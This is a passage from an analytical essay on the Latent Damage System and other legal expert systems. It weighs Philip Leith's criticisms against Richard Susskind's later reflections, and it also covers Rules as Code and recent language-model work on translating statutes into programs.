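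Leith does not mention *Murphy*, so the following test of his charge is not part of his argument. Suppose the builder in the earlier example laid the foundations in 1978, the house suffered damage in 1981, the owner could have discovered it in 1989, and the owner sues in 1991. The time limits of the 1986 Act survived *Murphy*, and under them the owner has until 1992 to sue. But after *Murphy* the owner cannot recover the cost of repairing the house from the builder in negligence. A 1988 program that assumes the owner has a right to sue would give the correct deadline for a claim that no longer exists. If its rules also covered when a building owner has a claim, some of them would now be wrong. This is possible, because Butterworths said the system guided users through the case law as well as the legislation.

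Leith's criticism is right here, but a textbook printed in 1988 would have failed in the same way. Lawyers know that they must look for cases decided since an old book was published, and Susskind's insistence on a legally informed user gave some protection, since *Murphy* was a famous decision. That protection was weakest for the users who most needed the program because they had bought it to avoid studying the area. Part of the system also kept its value, because the three-year period covers negligence generally, including bad advice from a surveyor or an accountant, and *Murphy* did not abolish those claims.

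Leith also says that law changes in small ways from one case to the next, as lawyers and judges fit it to particular facts. The Latent Damage System was less vulnerable to this kind of change than he supposes, because it left the user to decide what a reasonable owner would have known. Its rule on that question would not go out of date if judges began to answer the question differently.

Others in the field agree that maintenance was a serious weakness. Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, said in a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI* that academics built huge rule bases but had moved on by the time Parliament enacted a new rule. The organisation left with the program often had nobody who could write in its programming language. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, had a small business, DataLex, that built and sold expert systems on copyright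 and privacy law. In *Technology and the Professions*, Greenleaf (2017) called complex advisory systems exceptionally difficult to sustain and update. The ones that succeeded commercially, such as programs for tax returns and simple wills, had large markets and did not need frequent updating. The market for a system on latent damage was small, and the law changed within two years.

### The Alvey money

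Leith's last charge is that academics shaped their projects to suit their funder, the Alvey Programme, and had little reason to criticise the approved methods. The programme was a British government scheme for research in advanced computing, set up when ministers feared that the industry would move to Asia as shipbuilding had. It spent £200 million of public money, which Leith puts at about £500 million in 2009 prices, and companies added almost as much. An official evaluation judged the programme well organised. The programme's director, Brian Oakley, complained that the government had then failed to get industry to turn the results into products, but Leith thinks industry was sensible not to use them.

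The £200 million covered the whole Alvey programme, and Leith gives no figure for law's share, which must have been small. He asks what else the money could have bought for legal computing, and claims that Alvey "effectively killed off" every other approach, including search engines and citation systems for lawyers. That claim is too strong, because in 1990 Susskind described retrieval systems such as Lexis as dominant in legal computing and reported that researchers were trying to improve them. Leith's list of Alvey's dead ends is also out of date, since it includes natural language processing, which is now central to the industry, though it uses very different methods from Alvey's.

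The charge hardly applies to the Latent Damage System. A commercial publisher sold it, and the advertisement lists Capper at a law firm and Susskind at an accountancy firm. There is no evidence that Alvey paid for any of it. Alvey's enthusiasm may have helped create an audience for the package, but that would be hard to prove.

### Could the field revive?

In 2010 Leith found little activity in expert systems. Most of the demonstrations on one free website were jokes. He did find a health service site that took parents through questions about a sick child, but he called it a simple decision tree and only a distant relative of an expert system. Susskind, however, describes the Latent Damage System as a huge decision tree. If decision trees don't count, then the Latent Damage System, which Leith names as a publicly available expert system, wasn't one either, and his claim that none succeeded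 depends partly on how the term is defined.

Simpler programs were already in use. In *W(h)ither AI and Law?* (2004), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, Alastair Morrison pointed to systems with tens of thousands of rules that a company called SoftLaw had built for the Australian government. The London firms Linklaters and Clifford Chance sold online advice to companies' in-house lawyers. In the Australian state of Victoria, a program called GetAid assessed who qualified for legal aid, which freed lawyers from a tedious task. Morrison said that such systems do well in procedural and administrative law but cope badly where the law is uncertain or the facts are open to debate. Leith had argued against expert systems on the ground that procedure takes up most of a lawyer's time. Morrison cited him on this point but used it to suggest that the systems would spread. However, they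 meant rather different things by procedure, since Morrison had in mind tasks a program can do, such as listing the forms for a legal aid application, while Leith included skills it lacks, such as sensing that a judge is losing patience.

Governments have since become the main users. According to *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, Dutch agencies rely on rule-based systems to make legal decisions in bulk. The charge that these systems are little used fails there, but a badly designed one can damage the rights of people who never chose to use it. Officials deciding without such systems are not very reliable either. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, cites Dutch experiments that suggested officials got more than a fifth of decisions wrong under one welfare statute.

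Some governments now write law and code together, a practice known as Rules as Code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates its beginning to a New Zealand programme in 2018. Denmark began requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready" the same year. New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool. The French tax administration has coded parts of its law in Catala, a language in which exceptions override general rules, much as they do in a statute. Leith had expected governments to be more hesitant. When the body that changes a rule also maintains the code, at least somebody is responsible for keeping the two consistent. Someone who bought the Latent Damage System on its two floppy disks in 1988 had no such arrangement. A decision like *Murphy* would still surprise that body, because it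 comes from a court.

Academic work on traditional expert systems became scarce. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which presents a new one for Danish traffic law, treats a 2016 system for Islamic inheritance law as a notable exception. But large language models have brought researchers back to legal rules, because they can do much of the work of translating those rules into programs, which once took a knowledge engineer months. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a method in which one prompt turns part of European data protection law into if-then rules and a working program, which legal experts then correct. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) runs generated models of Dutch planning law to see whether they reach the same outcomes as existing models written by hand.

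*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) reports a system that converts regulations into code and checks whether a company complies. It beat rival methods by 3.1 to 12.3 points on a score that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Rules can also limit what a language model can produce. Garfield Law, a firm approved by the solicitors' regulator in England and Wales, uses expert systems for this purpose, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*.

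Easier translation also changes the maintenance problem. For *DeonticBench* (2026), researchers had models write Prolog from statutes. They considered translating each statute once into a permanent library, but chose to generate new code for every question, partly because this method still works when a statute is amended, without anyone having to maintain a library. This is the most direct answer so far to the criticism that rule bases do not keep up with changes in the law, but checking is still necessary. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which uses the British Nationality Act as a test forty years after the Imperial College program, notes that people still have to audit large rule sets by hand to keep them consistent.

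None of this addresses what the barristers told Leith and Morison. A program in *DeonticBench* passes only if it runs and its answer matches the one recorded as correct. Bench-Capon points out that a contested case has no such answer in advance, because the judge is making a rule for that case and for later ones. In the dispute over the house, a language model could write the limitation rules afresh on the morning of the trial, but the two sides would still disagree about whether a reasonable owner would have called a surveyor in year 9.

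## How Susskind has judged his early work since

Susskind has been commenting on the Latent Damage System for more than thirty years. His expectation that machines will do legal work has hardly changed in that time, but he has changed his mind about how they will do it.

### The forecast of 1990

The Denning Law Journal paper began as a report to the Council of Europe in January 1990. In it, Susskind divided the field's history into stages. Before 1970 there was only speculation. About five years of preliminary research followed, and then a decade in which some thirty projects around the world built prototypes. From 1985, companies tried to make money from the results. Susskind ended the paper by saying that artificial intelligence was generally expected to begin delivering "substantial business benefits" in the 1990s. He thought law was a particularly promising area, provided that investment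 was careful and sufficient.

Susskind's forecast was badly timed. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the bubble in expert systems burst in the late 1980s and a two-decade slump followed. In the lecture *The Future of the Professions* (2018), Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, similarly say that progress in AI began to stall soon after the Latent Damage System came out. If so, the slump was probably under way when Susskind wrote the forecast.

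Susskind was much less confident in the rest of the 1990 paper than in its ending. He complained of low returns, unsettled liability and a shortage of knowledge engineers. He also complained that the field had no standard method, so each team ran into problems that others had already solved. Nobody sold software designed for building legal systems, except for document drafting, and developers had to make do with unsuitable tools. The first of his ten pieces of advice was to start from a real business problem, because expert systems were too often "solutions looking for problems".

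This is very close to Leith's later complaint about user needs, but the two disagreed about how fundamental the problem was. Susskind's remedies were managerial, such as a feasibility study, quick prototypes and commitment from senior staff. Leith thought that lawyers' most valuable knowledge concerned procedure, judges and opponents, so a proper study of users would have led to a different kind of program.

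It is doubtful that the Latent Damage System followed Susskind's own first rule. A solicitor with a latent damage claim certainly had a problem, but the project seems to have started from the expertise available. According to Susskind and Susskind, Parliament passed a new Act, and the world's leading expert on it happened to chair the law school at Oxford.

Susskind gave Leith's theoretical objection one sentence in the 1990 paper and did not name him. He wrote that some theorists thought legal expert systems "misrepresent, distort and oversimplify" legal problem-solving, and replied that the most widely supported view was the one he had reached in his doctorate. He added that people had asked about feasibility less often since 1987, because working systems had in effect settled the question. That is a weak reply to Leith, who never denied that such a program could run and whose objection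 still applies if it runs on a distorted account of the law.

### From expert systems to the web

In the early 1990s Susskind joined Masons, a London law firm, and discovered the web. By the mid-1990s he was sure that information technology would change the legal world, and he recalls that most people thought he was "nuts". In 1998, when a survey found that only 39% of solicitors had internet access at work or at home, he predicted that within fifteen years people would turn to the internet first for guidance on any matter. When Susskind stepped down as adviser to the Lord Chief Justice in 2023, Michael Cross of the Law Gazette judged that the prediction had come true well within the fifteen years.

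Expert systems became less prominent in Susskind's books only gradually. The barrister Edis, reviewing *Transforming the Law* (2000) in *Will Justice trade in her scales for a mouse?*, reports that Susskind still expected them to do some legal work better than humans. Cross notes that AI had only "a bit part" in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008). Susskind now expected the disruption to come from other technologies, including automated document drafting and an electronic market for legal services.

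In an essay about *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (first published in 2013) for Oxford University Press's blog, Susskind connected the two periods through his definition of expert systems. He wrote that many specialists in the 1980s wanted to define them by their architecture, meaning their underlying technology, such as rules or neural networks. He had defined them by their function, as programs that make scarce legal knowledge more widely available and easier to get at. On that definition, a website that gives people legal guidance or drafts a document for them does what was "envisaged back in the 1980s", even if its designers built it quite differently.

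The 1990 paper states the goal of the field in almost the same words and classifies systems by the jobs they do, such as diagnosing a problem, planning a client's affairs or checking compliance, so Susskind did not invent this definition later to rescue a failure. However, the intended user in 1990 was a lawyer or a legally informed person, whereas in the later essay Susskind is chiefly concerned with people who cannot afford a lawyer. Leith recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that people once hoped to advise the public directly, but that the hope "quickly evaporated", partly because developers feared liability. Free guidance on the web therefore fulfils an old aim of the field, but one that Susskind's published limits had ruled out.

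The test of success has changed too. In the 1987 book, as Ennals quotes it, Susskind set out to bring expert systems "out of the textbook and into the marketplace". He used nearly the same phrase as the title of a conference paper that year. He was still hopeful in *The importance of commercial case studies in artificial intelligence and law*, where he wrote that for some projects the laboratory was "but a short step" from the market. These were hopes for a particular technology, and the success of other legal technologies would not fulfil them.

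A better defence of Susskind's early work is Susskind and Susskind's claim that many online tax and contract-drafting programs rely on the approach he was using in the 1980s. They call it the "knowledge-engineering" model and list it as one of six ways in which a society can share expertise. Almost 48 million Americans were using online software to prepare their tax returns. To the extent that these programs apply rules taken from experts, they count as expert systems by architecture as well as by function, so this defence doesn't depend on a broad definition. Tax was also Susskind's example in 1990 of what a diagnostic legal system might cover.

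Leith had written that any supposed working legal expert system turned out on inspection to be unused, over-promoted and little different from "a list of boxes to tick". That quotation may fairly describe a tax program, but "unused" is plainly wrong, because tens of millions of people use tax programs every year. However, these programs succeeded with tax returns, which nearly everyone has to file annually, and not with rare problems like latent damage.

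### The AI fallacy

In 2015 the two Susskinds published *The Future of the Professions*, the book on which they based their lecture of the same name. It still mentions the old program, the Latent Damage System, and Society for Computers and Law's *Book Review* (2015) jokes that the system gets more name checks than Lionel Messi during a Barcelona game. The book's main contribution to the argument about expert systems is the AI fallacy, the mistaken belief that a machine can match experts only if it replicates "the thinking processes of human specialists".

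Susskind and Susskind explain the fallacy through a mistake that Richard Susskind and his colleagues made. In the 1980s they believed that no computer could beat the world chess champion, because they assumed that the only way to build an expert-level program was to ask an expert how to do the task and write down the answer. Garry Kasparov could have offered a few tips, but he would have put the rest down to intuition and experience, which left nothing more to put into the program. His inability to explain how he played turned out not to matter, because in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat him by considering up to 330 million moves a second, whereas a great human player manages about a hundred in a turn.

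The Susskinds now agree that experts cannot explain much of what they do, and so give up much of the position Leith attacked. The point was already known in the 1980s. Ennals, reviewing the 1987 book, observed that experts find they cannot fully express their knowledge as rules.

Yet Susskind admits that the builders of expert systems expected too little of computers, because they ruled out every task that no expert could explain, whereas Leith thought they had expected too much. Susskind does not say that the rules in the Latent Damage System misrepresented the law. If anything, he now claims more for the system. In 1990 he said that such a program should assist the legal expert, not replace them, but in the lecture Susskind and Susskind say that its users "no longer had to consult a human expert like Phillip".

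The AI fallacy also exposes a gap in Leith's position. His evidence is almost entirely about programs made of explicit rules, and it supports the conclusion that nobody can write down a lawyer's skill as rules. But he also calls the selling of packaged legal expertise an idea that continues "to allure the unwary", which casts doubt on the product whatever technology it uses. To get from that conclusion to this broader doubt, he would need to assume that a machine can supply expertise only by following rules that an expert has stated, which is the AI fallacy.

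Chess is a convenient example for Susskind, though, because its rules define which moves are allowed and what counts as winning, so Deep Blue's programmers did not have to decide either. In the dispute over the cracked house, the parties disagree about what a reasonable owner would have done, and searching through possible moves cannot resolve that disagreement.

The lecture gives a closer example from law, a program that predicted decisions of the United States Supreme Court as accurately as leading legal scholars, using two hundred years of cases described by up to 240 variables. Susskind and Susskind say the program understands "nothing" about the law. But it can estimate which way a court will go when the rules leave the matter open, which a rule base cannot do. A client deciding whether to settle would pay for that estimate, but an advocate could not use it in court, because a forecast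 has no more legal force than the guesses of Bench-Capon's immigration officer.

The Susskinds would reply that when professionals insist no machine could exercise judgement, the right question is what problem judgement solves. Their answer is uncertainty, which machines with enough data can often handle better than people. With enough similar cases, the owner of the house might be able to use a program to find out how often courts have held that a crack like this one should have prompted a call to a surveyor. That would reduce the owner's uncertainty about how the judge will rule. It would help the judge much less, because the judge is uncertain about how the owner ought to have behaved, and could hardly settle that by looking up a prediction of their own ruling.

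In a later talk reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, Susskind gave lawyers the practical lesson that clients don't want lawyers, but the outcomes that lawyers bring. The reviewer for the Society for Computers and Law had already objected that Susskind did not know enough "stupid and venal people", and that many clients are not looking for the best advice. The reviewer's friends with small businesses had accountants who told them that they must not do a certain thing, even though it would save £500 and nobody was likely to notice, and the friends understood this as a suggestion to do it. The objection returns to Leith's question about user needs, because a designer who promises outcomes still has to find out which outcomes people want, and some of them won't tell a computer.

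### Process and outcome

In *How to Think About AI* (2025), Susskind uses the same idea to divide people into two groups. As Open Legal Blog Archive's *Why some people get AI wrong* (2025) summarises the chapter, process-thinkers care about how a system works and outcome-thinkers care about what it achieves. Susskind's example of a process-thinker is Noam Chomsky, who thought little of ChatGPT, and his example of an outcome-thinker is Henry Kissinger, who thought highly of it. Millard quotes Susskind as saying that for most of the 1980s he was himself "a fully paid-up member of the process-thinker camp".

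This seems inconsistent with the essay about *Tomorrow's Lawyers*, in which he described himself as the pragmatist of the 1980s who defined expert systems by function while others worried about architecture. That would make him an outcome-thinker. Both descriptions can be true, since he could define the goal by its results and still assume that only one method would reach it. The 1990 paper fits this reading. But he has emphasized a different description each time, depending on whether he wanted to show how consistent he had been or how much his views had changed.

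The new book also contains the closest thing to an explanation of why the approach did not spread. According to Millard, Susskind came to realise that turning law and expertise into enormous decision trees was not scalable. This is plausible, because a second system, on divorce for example, would have needed its own expert, tests and months of interviews, and almost none of the latent damage rules would have carried over. The explanation also agrees with the obstacles Susskind listed in 1990. It accounts for why people built so few systems, but not for why lawyers made so little visible use of the ones that existed, which is what Leith was trying to explain.

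Susskind's other remarks also concern the supply side. In the lecture, he mentions the general stall in AI. In *Foreword to the Computers & Law AI special issue*, Susskind (2025) recalls only that the Society for Computers and Law began with expert systems and that its attention shifted as more sophisticated technologies appeared.

In 2025, interviewers from the American Arbitration Association asked Susskind whether generative AI had changed his view, and he answered "yes and no". He said that he and others had foreseen in broad terms that computers would give legal guidance to non-experts. But in the 1980s and 1990s they had not conceived of anything as powerful and flexible as generative AI, and the speed of its arrival had left most of them "gasping".

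In the same interview, Susskind suggested that judges often give "ostensible reasons" for their decisions, which need not be the actual ones. This view is very different from the orderly picture of rules he took from Hart's school. Leith had used a similar scepticism to argue that a rule base leaves out what really decides cases, whereas Susskind uses it to argue that people should not demand more transparency from machines than they get from judges. One weakness of Susskind's argument is that even an ostensible reason gives the losing side something to attack on appeal, while an unexplained answer from a machine does not, however accurate it is.

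### Was it the first?

Susskind's claim that the Latent Damage System was the first commercial AI system for lawyers varies between sources. In the 2025 interview he qualified it with "I think", but those words are missing from the lecture. The biography in OECD's *Richard Susskind* has "fully operational" instead of "commercial", and Millard limits the claim to rule-based expert systems. Susskind made a more modest claim in Bay's interview, *Richard Susskind on AI, Book Writing With His Son*, saying only that he had developed "a commercially available expert system in law".

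Susskind's 1990 paper gives reason to doubt the broad version. In it, he treats expert systems as a branch of AI and counts document-drafting programs as expert systems. He dates commercial exploitation from 1985 and says that returns were low except for the American drafting programs, but he does not say when those programs went on sale. If lawyers could buy even one of them before 1988, the Latent Damage System was not the first commercial AI system for lawyers by the definition he was then using. The functional definition is broad enough to count today's websites as the fulfilment of his early work, but it also covers the earlier competitors.

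"Fully operational" could also describe other systems. RankDBLP lists 1987 conference papers on an expert system for screening pension plans for the American tax authority and on Greenleaf's DataLex project, though the titles don't show whether either program was in daily use. Millard's version is the most defensible. No earlier rule-based system that worked out answers to legal problems and that any lawyer could buy is known, though no systematic search for one is known either.

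### Silence on both sides

Susskind does not name Leith in the 1990 paper, the essay about *Tomorrow's Lawyers* or the lecture with Daniel. No reply to Leith has been found in his later books and interviews.

Leith, in turn, seems not to have commented on Susskind's later work. His most recent known text on the subject is the 2016 reprint of *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, whose abstract still contains the warning about the unwary. There is no record of his view of ChatGPT, which came out six years later.
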